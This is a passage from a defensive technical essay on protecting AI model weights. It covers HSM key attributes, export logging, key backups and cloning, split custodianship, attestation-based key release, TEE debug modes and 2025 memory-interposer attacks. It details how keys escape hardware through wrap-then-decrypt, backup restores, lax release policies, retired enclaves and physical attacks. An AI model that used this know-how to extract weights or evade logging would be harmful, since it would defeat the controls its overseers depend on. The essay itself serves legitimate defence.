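A simpler setup is probably enough for a key-encryption key for weights. The developer can make the key unextractable and let it encrypt and decrypt data, but not wrap or unwrap keys in the PKCS#11 sense. The HSM then handles each data key as 32 bytes of ordinary data. This is still envelope encryption, but nobody can use the key-encryption key to export another key. Because servers need the data keys, the HSM would have to return them unencrypted to the key service, whose memory would then need protection.

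### Defaults in current products

A key's safety often depends on default settings. Under Alibaba Cloud's published defaults for its HSM's PKCS#11 library, a new key is sensitive and extractable, and "wrap with trusted" is off, so any wrapping key can be used to export it. The permissions to wrap and to decrypt are off by default, but users can turn them on after creating a key, which makes wrap-then-decrypt possible.

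Alibaba Cloud's table also lists "extractable" as unchangeable after creation. An administrator who overlooked the setting would have to create a new key-encryption key and wrap every data key again. Even on a device that lets the owner turn off the setting later, the history attribute would still show that the key was once exportable.

Entrust's nShield HSMs implement "wrap with trusted" with a digital signature. According to Entrust's *Attributes*, a page of the nShield manual, the security officer role signs a certificate for each trusted wrapping key, and the HSM requires this certificate before it exports a protected key. If someone deletes the security officer role and creates it again, newly trusted wrapping keys can't export older protected keys. This is inconvenient, but it prevents someone from gaining access to old keys by setting up a new officer. Entrust also warns that keys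 not marked as sensitive have low security, particularly if they are extractable.

Thales' *PKCS #11 Attributes* describes an additional "export" attribute, which allows a key to be used to encrypt other keys for export from the HSM. Only the security officer, not ordinary users, can set it.

In 2021, Focardi and Luccio knew of only one cloud HSM, AWS CloudHSM, whose documentation recommended "wrap with trusted". The advice was general and did not mention the attacks. AWS instead emphasised templates that give a key preset attributes on import. Focardi and Luccio thought these templates gave a false sense of security, because users could change the attributes afterwards.

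The rules about changing attributes have not always been clear, even to specialists. In 2021 someone testing many devices asked the OASIS committee how "wrap with trusted" should behave. Replying for the committee, Daniel acknowledged several unclear points about which attributes users could change and said the work would have to wait for version 3.2.

Managed key services avoid most of these problems by not offering export. AWS's KMS and Google's Cloud KMS have no command that returns a key-encryption key, even in wrapped form. Microsoft's Azure Key Vault allows export, but only of keys that the customer created as exportable, and only to machines that pass an attestation check. A customer of a service without export can't make the mistake that Alibaba Cloud's defaults make easy, but also can't move a key created in the service to another provider.

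### "Non-exportable" keys in software

Some software, including Windows, can store a private key without dedicated hardware and refuse to export it. This stops an employee from copying the key by accident, and it stops programs that use only the normal commands. But the key is still in the computer's memory or on its disk, and software on the same computer enforces the restriction. Someone with full control of the computer can read the key from memory or disable the check, and free tools for this exist. These tools don't use the export command, so an export log doesn't record the copying.

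An HSM itself checks whether a key may be exported, and the host computer can't read the HSM's memory. An intruder with full control of the host can send commands to the HSM but can't change how it responds.

PKCS#11 attributes do not show whether a key is protected by hardware or software. The OASIS guide explains that a PKCS#11 "device" may be entirely software. Such a program can report a key as sensitive and never extractable, just as an HSM does. A developer that tests its systems with a software token and then forgets to switch to the HSM would see the same attributes.

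The guide also says that a device without protected memory may encrypt its keys under a master key, perhaps one derived from the user's PIN. If the PIN has six digits, a thief who copies the encrypted keys has only a million PINs to try. Even at a tenth of a second per attempt, one processor core could try them all in about 28 hours.

Physical devices may also leave part of the check to software. A reader's comment on secgroup's *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* page describes smart cards that have no command for wrapped export. The card sends the plain key to the manufacturer's library on the computer, and the library wraps it. Anyone who bypassed the library would get the plain key. This is only one commenter's account, but a developer can ask its supplier whether the hardware does the wrapping.

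### The single entry in the log

If the HSM logs exports, each export leaves one entry, for a wrapping operation. At best, the entry records who requested the export, when, which key was exported and which key wrapped it. The log does not record any later use of the exported copy.

In the earlier example, fifty servers unwrapped 200 data keys each. If they reload the model once a week, the log gains 520,000 routine entries a year, and a thief who exports the key-encryption key adds one more entry.

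The single log entry that records the export should trigger an alarm. An unauthorised unwrapping request is hard to spot among thousands of similar legitimate ones, but a developer may export its key-encryption key once a year or never. Administrators would know about any planned export in advance, so false alarms should be rare. If the developer misses this entry, no later entry will reveal the export.

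The alarm has to check the log field that identifies the exported key, because the key-encryption key can also appear in routine entries, where it wraps other keys. Some developers use the HSM's wrap command to protect new data keys, which would add 200 such entries for the example model. An alarm for every wrapping operation would go off constantly, and staff would soon ignore it. If a device's log doesn't identify the exported key, the developer can hardly tell an export of the key-encryption key from routine wrapping.

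Wrap-then-decrypt leaves a little more evidence. If the HSM logs everything, it records the wrapping of the target key and then a decryption with the same wrapping key. An intruder who imports their own wrapping key leaves an unwrapping entry and then a wrapping entry, and performs the final decryption outside the device. Other rare events, such as the creation of an extractable key or a change to the list of trusted keys, should also trigger an alarm because they may come before an export. If the key-encryption key is unextractable, a failed attempt to wrap it is a strong sign of an intruder, since no legitimate program would try.

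All this depends on the operator having turned on the necessary logging. A developer can check its own setup by exporting a test key that protects nothing and seeing whether the alarm goes off.

The alarm may still save the weights, even though it cannot bring the key back. A thief also needs the encrypted files, which can take hours to copy. If the thief starts copying only after getting the key, a developer that responds within minutes can cut off outbound traffic before much of the model leaves. If the thief already has the files, the developer learns from the alarm only that the weights are probably lost.

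## Backups, imported keys and copies kept in software

If an HSM refuses every export, nobody can steal its keys with a command, but the owner can still lose them. If a fire destroys the only HSM that holds a developer's key-encryption key, nobody can unwrap the data keys, and every weight file encrypted under them is useless. Owners therefore keep spare copies. Thales' *Backup and Restore* recommends making several backups, storing one at a remote location in case of flood or fire, and rehearsing the recovery plan every six months. This is sensible advice for preventing loss, but a thief could take any of the copies and use it without adding an entry to the original HSM's log.

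### Cloning between HSMs

The safest backup is a second HSM that holds the same key. Cloning copies a key from one HSM to another in encrypted form, so the plain key never appears outside the hardware. Thales' Luna HSMs use a secret called the cloning domain to control where keys can go. Thales' *Domain Planning* explains that a copy fails unless the sending and receiving partitions (separate compartments for keys) share this secret. This keeps an owner's keys on that owner's HSMs.

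Anyone who has the domain secret and can log in to the source partition could therefore clone the key into a Luna HSM of their own. On models with password login, the secret is a text string that administrators type, and the owner has to trust them not to share it. On other models, the secret is on a physical token, and the owner can split the secret among several people so that nobody can clone a key alone.

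Newer firmware also gives auditors a weaker assurance. Before version 7.8.0, an owner of a Luna HSM with token login could be sure that a key had never left its original domain. Partitions can now have up to three domains, and Thales promises only that the key has never been outside "a domain under your control".

A Luna HSM logs cloning only if the operator selects the right category, which Thales' *Audit Log Categories and HSM Events* gives as key management. Thales names five events that the device logs whatever its settings, including tampering and erasure, but cloning is not among them. Thales' *Configuring and Using Audit Logging* suggests recording only the first use of each key, to save the HSM's processing capacity, unless someone requires more detail. With that setting, the log would be almost useless for counting decryptions.

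Amazon's CloudHSM service lets customers clone a cluster, or group of HSMs, into another region, so a "non-exportable" key can exist on two continents. In a walk-through on its blog, AWS creates an AES-256 key with the extractable setting off and then copies it to a second cluster. The copy works because both clusters started from the same backup and share a masking key, which is used only to synchronise keys between HSMs and cannot be exported.

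Hardware still confines a cloned key, so the key has not escaped. But its uses appear in the second cluster's log, and a developer that reads only the first log will miss them. The second cluster also starts with the users and passwords that the first had at the time of the backup, and administrators have to repeat later changes by hand. If they remove a departing engineer from only one cluster, the engineer's password still works on the other.

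### Backups that only matching hardware can open

CloudHSM also periodically backs up each cluster's users, keys and policies. AWS says that the HSM encrypts this data before sending it out, and that AWS does not have the key to decrypt it. According to an answer on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer forum, customers cannot download the backups and can restore them only to genuine AWS HSMs in their own account.

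An intruder who took over the account could start a new cluster from a backup, but would still need an HSM user's password to use the keys. Copying a backup and creating a cluster are AWS API calls, so CloudTrail should record them. Both are rare enough to justify an alarm.

Restoring an old backup can undo later security changes. AWS describes removing unwanted keys or users as a two-step process, because a key deleted from the HSM can come back with an old backup. The same applies to passwords, so one that leaked last year and was then changed should still work on a cluster restored from a two-year-old backup.

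Microsoft's Managed HSM takes what the company calls blind backups, whose contents Microsoft cannot read. Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM* explains that a key provided by the customer wraps each backup, and that the service can restore the backup only inside a Managed HSM that the customer owns. The customer then has to protect whatever proves ownership of the HSM.

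### Splitting the master key among custodians

For a Managed HSM, that proof is the security domain, an encrypted file that includes user credentials and the data encryption key unique to that HSM. Microsoft cannot recover this file if the customer loses it. To create it, the customer supplies three to ten RSA public keys and chooses a quorum, the number of matching private keys needed to open the file. Different people then hold the private keys.

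The service uses Shamir's secret sharing, which relies on the fact that two points determine a line, three points a parabola, and so on. For a quorum of two, the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each custodian gets a different point on the line. Real systems use very large numbers, but a small example can use remainders after division by 11. If the secret is 5 and the line is f(x) = 5 + 3x, the first three shares are f(1) = 8, f(2) = 0 and f(3) = 3. Any two custodians can work out the line and therefore the secret. A custodian with only the first share learns nothing about the secret, because for each possible secret from 0 to 10 there is exactly one line through that point.

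The choice of quorum trades the risk of loss against the risk of theft. The table below assumes, for illustration, that each custodian has a 5 percent chance per year of losing their piece and a separate 5 percent chance of having a copy stolen.

| Arrangement | Owner can no longer rebuild the secret | Thief can rebuild the secret |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 5% | 5% |
| Two full copies | 0.25% | 9.75% |
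| Any two of four shares | 0.05% | 1.4% |
| Any three of five shares | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All of three shares | 14.3% | 0.01% |

A second full copy nearly eliminates the risk of loss but almost doubles the risk of theft. Splitting the secret into shares can reduce both risks. The figures assume that accidents are independent, but one burglary could take several shares if the custodians work in the same building. Microsoft recommends keeping the private keys offline, in safes at separate locations, and reviewing the arrangement at least quarterly. It also recommends a quorum of at least three people, although its own example requires only two of four.

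To rebuild an HSM after a disaster, Microsoft lists these steps:

1. The customer creates a new Managed HSM.
2. The customer puts it into recovery mode, and it generates a key pair to protect the transfer.
3. On a local computer, which can be offline, the quorum's private keys decrypt the security domain. The computer encrypts it again for the new HSM, and the customer uploads it.
4. The customer backs up the new HSM, even though it is still empty.
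5. The customer restores the old HSM's latest full backup, with all its keys and permissions.

The old HSM takes no part in this and may no longer exist, so it logs nothing. Someone who stole the security domain, enough private keys and a backup could follow the same steps. Microsoft warns that such a thief might create their own Managed HSM and decrypt the data. That HSM could log every use of the keys, but the logs would be in the thief's account.

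An administrator may also be able to get around the split, because anyone with the Managed HSM Administrator role can download the security domain again with a new set of protecting keys. An administrator who generated all those keys on one laptop would hold the whole quorum alone. Microsoft advises customers to set alerts for the "SecurityDomainBackup" operation, and this alert is essential when the HSM protects a developer's weights.

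Downloading the security domain again changes only the keys that protect it, not the domain itself. This is enough if a custodian loses a USB drive and no thief has the old file. A thief with the old file and a quorum of the old keys can still open the file.

### Keys that began outside the service

Some customers generate a key themselves and load a copy into a cloud KMS, a practice called "bring your own key". According to AWS, they may do this because they need to prove that the key came from a good source of randomness, want to reuse an existing key, or want to own the original and keep it outside AWS.

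AWS requires customers who import a key to keep a copy outside AWS, and recommends storing an exportable copy in a key management system such as an HSM (*Protecting imported key material*). AWS does not keep imported keys as durably as keys it generates, and cannot restore them automatically after certain region-wide failures. Customers can delete an imported key immediately, but must wait at least seven days to delete one that AWS generated. AWS advises storing the cloud key's identifiers next to the outside copy, which helps with recovery but also lets anyone who steals both learn what the key decrypts.

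CloudTrail can record only what happens inside AWS. Customers may download public keys, for example, and AWS's *Example offline operations* notes that the logs "do not record the use of the public key outside of AWS KMS". That is harmless, because public keys are meant for everyone. But CloudTrail also can't record the use of the copy of an imported key-encryption key that is kept outside AWS, and an unrecorded use of that copy could mean stolen weights.

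According to AWS's *Special considerations for imported key material*, the company doesn't publish the format of its KMS's symmetric ciphertext and doesn't support decrypting it outside KMS, even with the right key. A thief with an outside copy of an imported key therefore couldn't simply give a wrapped data key to a standard decryption program.

This is a weak defence, since AWS has described most of the method on its blog. For each request, the KMS generates a random number, N, and uses the main key, K, to compute a one-time key, K_d = HMAC-SHA256(K, context), where the context consists of a counter, some constants and N. It encrypts the data key under K_d with AES-GCM and returns the result together with N. A thief who has K and this output lacks only the constants and the exact layout, and could probably work them out by importing a known key into their own AWS account. A developer should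 assume that an outside copy of K is enough to unwrap its data keys. Imported RSA private keys lack even this obstacle, because AWS uses standard formats for them.

Google's import process protects a key on its way to the cloud. According to Google Cloud's *Key import*, the service creates a temporary pair of wrapping keys, and the customer's computer wraps the new key with the public one before sending it. If the new key is going into an HSM, the private wrapping key never leaves Google's HSMs. But the recommended tool starts with unwrapped key material on the customer's computer. The example in *Import a key version into Cloud KMS* writes 32 random bytes to a file in the user's home directory, and Google says to use that key only for testing. If a developer did this with a real key, copies could remain in the file, in the computer's backups, or on its disk after the file is deleted.

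Azure's method can move a key from one HSM to another without exposing it. The customer creates an exchange key in Azure, takes its public half to an offline computer connected to the source HSM, and exports the target key wrapped under that public half. Microsoft notes that the source HSM must allow wrapped export, which is typically off by default, so the customer has to control who else can export keys. The original key remains in the source HSM unless someone deletes it, and Azure's log does not cover what happens there.

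Few of the reasons for importing a key apply to model weights. A developer encrypting a new model has no older files that need the same key, so it can let the service generate the key in hardware. The developer then relies on the provider not to lose the key, but has no outside copy to guard.

### Plain copies, and the theft of SecurID seeds

The least protected backup is a copy of the key itself, saved in a file or pasted into a password manager. Anyone who opens the file or entry can use the key anywhere, and the only trace may be a record in the file server or password manager that someone opened or exported it.

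The 2011 theft from the security company RSA shows that hardware gives little protection to a secret that is also stored elsewhere. RSA's SecurID fobs display a six-digit login code that changes about once a minute. Each fob computes its codes from a stored random value called a seed. Sophos explains that the customer's login server holds the same seeds and repeats the calculation to check each code. A correct code therefore doesn't prove that someone has the fob, because anyone with the seed can compute it.

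RSA also had copies, and the intruders went after them. *The RSA Hack, Ten Years On* (Ladkin, 2021) attributes the theft to a Chinese state actor and notes that some of those involved spoke publicly only after their ten-year confidentiality agreements expired. Todd Leetham, who was tracking the intruders through the company's network, recalled in Wired's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told* that he almost caught up with them after three or four days.

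According to a second-hand account, *It's time to tell the whole truth about the RSA hack*, the server that held the seeds was supposed to have no network connection. Instead, it sat behind a firewall and connected every 15 minutes to release encrypted seeds, which RSA put on CDs for customers. RSA also kept the seeds as a backup.

Every seed was stored in a hardware fob, but the thieves didn't need to open any fobs because the seeds were also in a backup. The backup was small, since ten million seeds of 128 bits each take up only 160 megabytes. Some customers also required a PIN. Where a seed alone was enough to log in, the customer's log would have shown a normal login under the rightful user's name.

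### Signing keys on identity servers

In December 2020, investigators exposed the SolarWinds campaign, named after a software company whose updates the intruders had altered. That month, the US National Security Agency published *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms*, which describes what intruders could do after getting into a victim's network. Many organisations run their own identity server, and cloud services accept the login tokens it signs.

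According to the NSA advisory quoted in Schneier's *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)*, intruders took over parts of this login system on the victim's premises and stole the private signing key. They then forged tokens to reach the victim's cloud data. The NSA wrote that attackers had used the technique since at least 2017.

The advisory describes a method used against many organisations and does not establish whether any particular stolen key had ever been in an HSM. The stolen keys were probably in software, or in hardware that allowed export, since the intruders copied them. The NSA also describes a variation for intruders who could not obtain the key, so it did not expect the theft to succeed everywhere.

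As in the Microsoft case, an organisation can find the forgeries by checking the cloud service's log for logins that its own server never approved.

### LastPass and the engineer's vault

The 2022 breach of LastPass, a password manager, is closer to the theft of encrypted weights. The company kept encrypted backups of customer data in Amazon's cloud storage, and the thief needed both access to the files and the means to decrypt them.

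Dark Reading reported that only four engineers had the decryption keys. The intruder attacked one of them at home, through a vulnerable media player on the engineer's computer, and installed software that recorded keystrokes. This gave the intruder access to the engineer's corporate password vault. Alberta's privacy regulator, the OIPC, quotes LastPass as saying that the intruder then exported the vault's entries and shared folders, including secure notes with the "access and decryption keys" for the production backups. The regulator's decision gives the dates as 8 to 22 September 2022.

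In effect, any one of four people could unlock the backups. This protects very well against loss, but at the invented 5 percent rate in the table above, the yearly chance of theft would be 18.5 percent. Encryption no longer protected the notes once the intruder could open the vault as the engineer.

My TechDecisions lists three types of encryption on the storage. With one, SSE-KMS, the key stays in Amazon's KMS and the thief needs permission to use it. With another, SSE-C, the customer supplies its own key with every request and Amazon does not store it, so the customer has to keep it elsewhere. SSE-C fits the report that the thief needed decryption keys LastPass had generated. None of these accounts says that those keys had ever been in an HSM, but the copies in the notes were usable text either way.

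Because the stolen credentials were valid, investigators had difficulty telling the intruder's activity from the engineer's. Amazon's threat-detection service raised an alert when the intruder tried to use cloud roles for unauthorised actions. An intruder who had done only what the credentials allowed might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### A second copy of the weights instead of the key

A developer can protect its weights against the loss of a key without copying the key. It encrypts two copies of the weights with different data keys, and wraps each copy's data keys under a separate key-encryption key. A different HSM generates each key-encryption key and never exports it. If one HSM fails, the developer can still decrypt the other copy. Similarly, if customers want an outside party to be able to decrypt their data, AWS advises them to encrypt it under a key that is independent of the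 KMS instead of sharing an imported key.

Running a second key service, with its own administrators, access policy and log, costs more than storing a second copy of the model. At an assumed $23 per terabyte per month, storing a second copy of the two-terabyte model costs $46 a month. Doing the same for a thousand training checkpoints of that size would cost $46,000 a month, so a developer might do it only for finished models. The developer should make both copies as soon as training ends, while it still has the unencrypted weights. Otherwise it will have to decrypt the first copy to make the second.

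The developer can use less storage by keeping one set of data keys and wrapping it twice, once under each key-encryption key. For the example model, this adds 200 wrapped keys, which take up well under a megabyte. This method protects against the loss of either key-encryption key, but not against damage to the weight files. A thief who gets the data keys can also read every copy of the model, whereas with separate data keys they could read only one.

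Either version adds risk, because a thief needs to compromise only one of two systems. If each has a 1 percent chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 2 percent. A backup of the key adds a similar risk, but a thief who rebuilds the key from it can decrypt the weights without either HSM. An intruder who misuses the second key still has to go through its HSM, so the logging guarantee holds with two independent keys, provided the developer collects and reads both logs.

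The second log should also be much easier to read. Servers use the first key thousands of times a week, but the developer needs the second only in an emergency or a rehearsal, so every unexpected entry in the second log deserves immediate investigation. If the developer can accept a slower recovery, it could keep the second HSM switched off in a safe.

The two systems have to be independent. If both keys are in the same cloud account, one stolen administrator login may be enough to use or delete both. Using a second provider prevents this, but the developer then has to trust another company that has physical access to a key service that can unlock the model. A separate HSM on the developer's own premises avoids both problems, but it requires more engineering and the developer has to secure the building.

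How much a developer should protect a key against loss depends partly on whether the model is in use. Servers that have already loaded the model hold readable weights in memory and keep working after the key is lost. If the developer notices the loss in time, it could in principle encrypt the weights again from a running server. But the serving program would need a function for sending the weights out, which an intruder could also use. Keeping a second encrypted copy of the weights is safer than adding that function. For an old checkpoint that nobody expects to need, the developer may reasonably accept the risk of loss and keep neither a second copy nor a backup of the key.

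The developer has to rehearse recovery for the models it wants to keep, since an untested second copy may turn out to be unreadable. Each rehearsal only needs to decrypt one of the model's 200 files. Unwrapping that file's data key and checking the file tests the HSM, the permissions and the alarm, and exposes only 0.5 percent of the weights. Checksums can show whether the other encrypted files are intact.

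## Keys released to attested machines, and debug modes that expose them

Each server that starts up to run the model must receive a key that decrypts the weights. The developer can require that the key go only to a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is designed to prevent the host machine from reading its memory, and only after the TEE has proved which program it is running. The log then records a release to a protected machine. That record is accurate only if the proof is genuine and the host cannot read the TEE's memory, and researchers have shown that both conditions can fail on current hardware.

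### What an attestation proves

When a TEE starts, the hardware computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software it loads. On request, the hardware issues an attestation, which is a signed statement of the measurement, the machine's security settings and its firmware version. The signing key traces back to the manufacturer. A recipient checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with the value it expects.

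A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe. If an intruder puts malicious code on the machine that builds the program, the TEE will correctly attest to the malicious version, and the developer will have approved its measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a fully repeatable build process as one protection, which lets two parties build the program separately from the same source code and check that the results match.

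An attestation also describes the machine at one moment. AMD's version covers the initial contents of a virtual machine's memory, so the measurement stays the same if an intruder later takes over a program running there.

The weights also have to reach the accelerators that do most of the arithmetic. NVIDIA's recent accelerators have their own TEE. According to NVIDIA, each chip has a private signing key fused into it at the factory, and up to eight accelerators can work together over encrypted links. But Intel notes that an accelerator's TEE relies on the processor's TEE to establish trust in the accelerator and to manage the data passing between them. If the processor's TEE fails, the accelerator's protection can fail too.

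### How Azure releases a key

Microsoft calls its version of this Secure Key Release. The tutorial from Microsoft for a confidential virtual machine, one that runs entirely inside a TEE, goes as follows:

1. The developer creates a key in Azure's HSMs, marks it exportable and attaches a release policy, which lists the facts an attestation must contain.
2. The developer gives the virtual machine's account permission to request a release, and no other permission over keys.
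3. The virtual machine has a temporary pair of RSA keys. The private one stays inside the protected machine.
4. The processor signs a report about the machine. Azure's attestation service checks the report and returns a signed token that lists the verified facts, which Microsoft calls claims, and includes the temporary public key.
5. The virtual machine sends the token to the key service and asks for the key.
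6. The key service compares the claims with the policy. If they match, it wraps the key so that only the holder of the temporary private key can unwrap it, and sends it back.

Someone who intercepts the reply gets only ciphertext. Copying the token also helps an attacker little, because the reply cannot be decrypted without the private key inside the virtual machine. But the token is valid for eight hours, so the service may release a key at seven in the evening based on a check made at noon.

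The key has to be exportable because releasing it is an export, though a more restricted one than the wrapped exports that ordinary HSM commands allow. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the key service unwraps a data key and sends only that, whereas Azure sends the key that the HSM was holding. If a developer used this feature for its key-encryption key, every server would receive a copy of that key.

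In the earlier example, fifty servers unwrapped 200 data keys each, which produced 10,000 log entries. If Azure released the key-encryption key instead, the log would have 50 entries, one per server. Each server would then unwrap the 200 data keys in its own memory, which adds no entries. Each server could also unwrap the data keys of any other model that uses the same key-encryption key, so a developer that uses Secure Key Release should release a separate key for each model. AWS's KMS avoids the problem because it keeps the key-encryption key and returns an unwrapped data key encrypted for the requesting enclave (AWS's term for its TEE).

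According to Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)*, the key service accepts claims only from Microsoft's own attestation service. Microsoft therefore runs the host machine, the service that attests it and the HSM. This can protect the weights from an intruder on the host, but it helps much less if the developer doesn't trust Microsoft.

The policy in the tutorial's sample output is also not marked immutable, so someone with the right permission could replace it. An immutable policy prevents this, but the developer then needs a new key whenever the conditions change.

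### NVIDIA's design for models on customers' machines

NVIDIA published a reference architecture, with documentation last updated in June 2026, for a harder case in which a developer's proprietary model runs on hardware that the customer controls. NVIDIA presents the design as a way to resolve a conflict between AI developers, who protect their weights by keeping the model on their own servers, and the many customers who want to process sensitive data on theirs. The developer delivers the model encrypted, and the key is released only after attestation. The slowdown should be small, since *Confidential AI Solutions*, also from NVIDIA, describes performance as near-native.

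In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer builds and signs the software image, encrypts the model, and loads the keys and release policy into an on-premises KMS. When the customer's machine starts, a verifier sends it a nonce, a random single-use value. The machine has to include the nonce in its evidence, so nobody can replay an old attestation. The evidence covers the processor, the accelerators and the software together. The verifier rejects unexpected firmware or measurements, disabled security features, revoked certificates and any accelerator in a state the policy doesn't allow. The key service also confirms the requester's identity before it releases the key.

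The sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* turns off remote login and the administrator's command line inside the virtual machine. It also requires someone to register the hash of the software image before the key service releases any production key. In Azure's less strict tutorial, an administrator logs in to the virtual machine and runs a script that fetches the key. This is fine for a demonstration, but any intruder with the same rights could fetch the key the same way.

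### One entry for the release, and none for what follows

As with any key service, the log records the key's release but not what the program does with the key afterwards. In NVIDIA's list, the program next reads the model and starts accepting requests, and neither step involves the key service.

Attestation makes the log entry more informative. When a Nitro Enclave asks AWS's KMS for a data key, the log includes the enclave's measurement, so an investigator can see which version of the program received the key. If the developer has checked that this version loads the weights once and then erases the key, one entry should again correspond to one decryption. An entry with only an account name can't support that conclusion, because the account could have been running any program.

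The TEE could keep its own log, but the entries would have to pass through the host to reach the developer, and a hostile host could block them. The developer could have the program stop serving when it gets no confirmation that its entries arrived. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* lists audit integration among the parts of the key-release service, so a developer could at least have records of key releases sent to its own monitoring system. This is especially important if the KMS is on the customer's premises, where the customer might otherwise control the only log.

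### Debug modes

The main TEE platforms have a debug mode that lets the host look inside the TEE, because engineers struggle to fix a program they can't observe. This mode is a setting of the TEE itself, unlike the separate debugging environments where engineers read crash dumps. The table shows what debug mode exposes on each platform.

| Platform | What the host can see in debug mode | Sign in the attestation | Condition that refuses it |
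|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Whatever the enclave writes to its console | Measurements consist entirely of zeros | The measurement must equal that of the approved program |
| Intel SGX | The enclave's memory, which a debugger can also change | A debug flag among the enclave's attributes | The flag must be off |
| Intel TDX | The virtual machine's memory and processor state | A debug flag among the virtual machine's attributes | The flag must be off |
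| AMD SEV-SNP | The virtual machine's memory, decrypted at the host's request | A debug flag in the virtual machine's launch settings | The flag must be off |
| NVIDIA accelerators | Data that debugging and profiling tools collect from the accelerator | The accelerator's debug status | The status must be "disabled" |

In AWS's debug mode, every program has the same all-zero measurement. If a developer allows zeros in the key policy during testing and forgets to remove them, the policy will accept any program that runs in debug mode under an authorised account. This mode looks milder than the other debug modes because the host can read only the console, but an accepted program could print the key there.

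On the Intel and AMD platforms, the measurement does not cover the debug flag, so an approved program has the same measurement with debugging on or off. A policy that checks only the measurement would release the key in both cases, unless the attestation service had already rejected the machine.

NVIDIA's accelerators have a separate developer mode for debugging. NVIDIA says that in the normal protected mode, firewalls block developer tools such as Nsight Systems, which engineers use to find out why a program is slow. Engineers who want to switch modes are therefore likely to be doing ordinary performance work.

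Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a debug-mode enclave can decrypt the weights, it is "probably possible to decrypt them outside of the TEE as well". On most of these platforms, the host could copy the data key from the enclave's memory. A key service that releases a key to a debug-mode enclave may also not be checking attestations properly. A developer can test this by having a debug-mode enclave request a worthless test key held under the same policy as the real one. The service should refuse. As with crash dumps, engineers who need debug mode can use a test model encrypted under a key that protects nothing else.

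### A policy with and without the debug condition

The policy in Azure's tutorial has two conditions. In simplified form, it reads:

```
x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-attestation-type        equals  sevsnpvm
x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-compliance-status       equals  azure-compliant-cvm
```

The first line requires a genuine AMD SEV-SNP machine, and the second requires a configuration that Azure counts as compliant. The same policy with an explicit debug condition reads:

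```
x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-attestation-type        equals  sevsnpvm
x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-compliance-status       equals  azure-compliant-cvm
x-ms-isolation-tee.x-ms-sevsnpvm-is-debuggable  equals  false
```

The third line is worth adding because it is short and doesn't depend on how Azure defines compliance, though it changes nothing today if Azure already denies compliant status to machines in debug mode, as it may. None of the policies in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* tests for debug mode on Intel or AMD hardware, and developers tend to copy examples.

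The larger gap in both versions is that neither specifies a program. A virtual machine with the right account and hardware would pass regardless of the software it was running. Some of Microsoft's other examples are stricter. One for containers requires a particular hash of the container settings, and another accepts only the virtual machine with a particular identifier. A policy for model weights should specify the approved program as well as exclude debug mode.

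Attestations seem hard to validate correctly in practice. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 84 percent of respondents reported challenges with doing so.

### Retired enclaves

Suppose a developer fixes a flaw in its serving program and adds the new version's measurement to the key policy. If the old measurement stays in the policy, an intruder who controls a host can start the old version, let it obtain the key with a truthful attestation, and then exploit the flaw to extract the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The old program is easy to get because its code was never secret and the host has probably stored a copy.

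The log would show a key release to a program that the policy still approves. An alarm for retired measurements might catch the release, but removing those measurements from the policy prevents it. The developer then has to update every server, because servers with the old version can't load the model.

A policy that checks who signed the program, rather than its exact measurement, saves work at every update but is particularly exposed because it accepts every version the developer has ever signed. One of Microsoft's SGX examples adds a minimum security version number to exclude old releases. But Microsoft's virtual machine tutorial says that release policies can only test whether a claim equals a value, so a developer should confirm that the minimum works before relying on it.

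### Physical attacks on TEEs in 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers showed that the ciphertext a TEE keeps in memory can be very useful to someone who can open the server. However, the *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, a language model developer, states that memory dumps yield "nothing useful" because data outside the TEE's processor is only ever ciphertext.

The WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks all use an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the interposers at $50 to $1,000. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* describes how WireTap broke Intel's SGX and Battering RAM broke both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Those two attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

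TEE.fail extended the attack to DDR5, which current servers use. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted cryptographic keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. In some cases these included secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. The researchers could then run AI workloads outside any TEE while passing NVIDIA's attestation checks. According to CyberInsider, their equipment cost less than $1,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must also take over the operating system's kernel, but the server's owner can easily do that. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

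The common weakness is in how the processor encrypts memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext while the key is unchanged. An observer who sees a ciphertext repeat knows the data has repeated, and can sometimes work out secrets from these patterns without breaking the cipher. Intel's earlier SGX for consumer processors resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption with every write. Fixing the weakness in server processors would require a change to their encryption hardware, so owners can't do it with an update.

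Intel and AMD both replied that their products do not promise to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected and does not change the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation. SecurityWeek reported that, after Battering RAM, Intel pointed to an encryption feature on some Xeon processors that can add protection, and urged customers to secure their machines physically.

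AMD sometimes fixes flaws that it considers out of scope. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, another attack on SEV-SNP also required physical access, and AMD released firmware updates for it in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. AMD may have treated that attack differently because new firmware could help.

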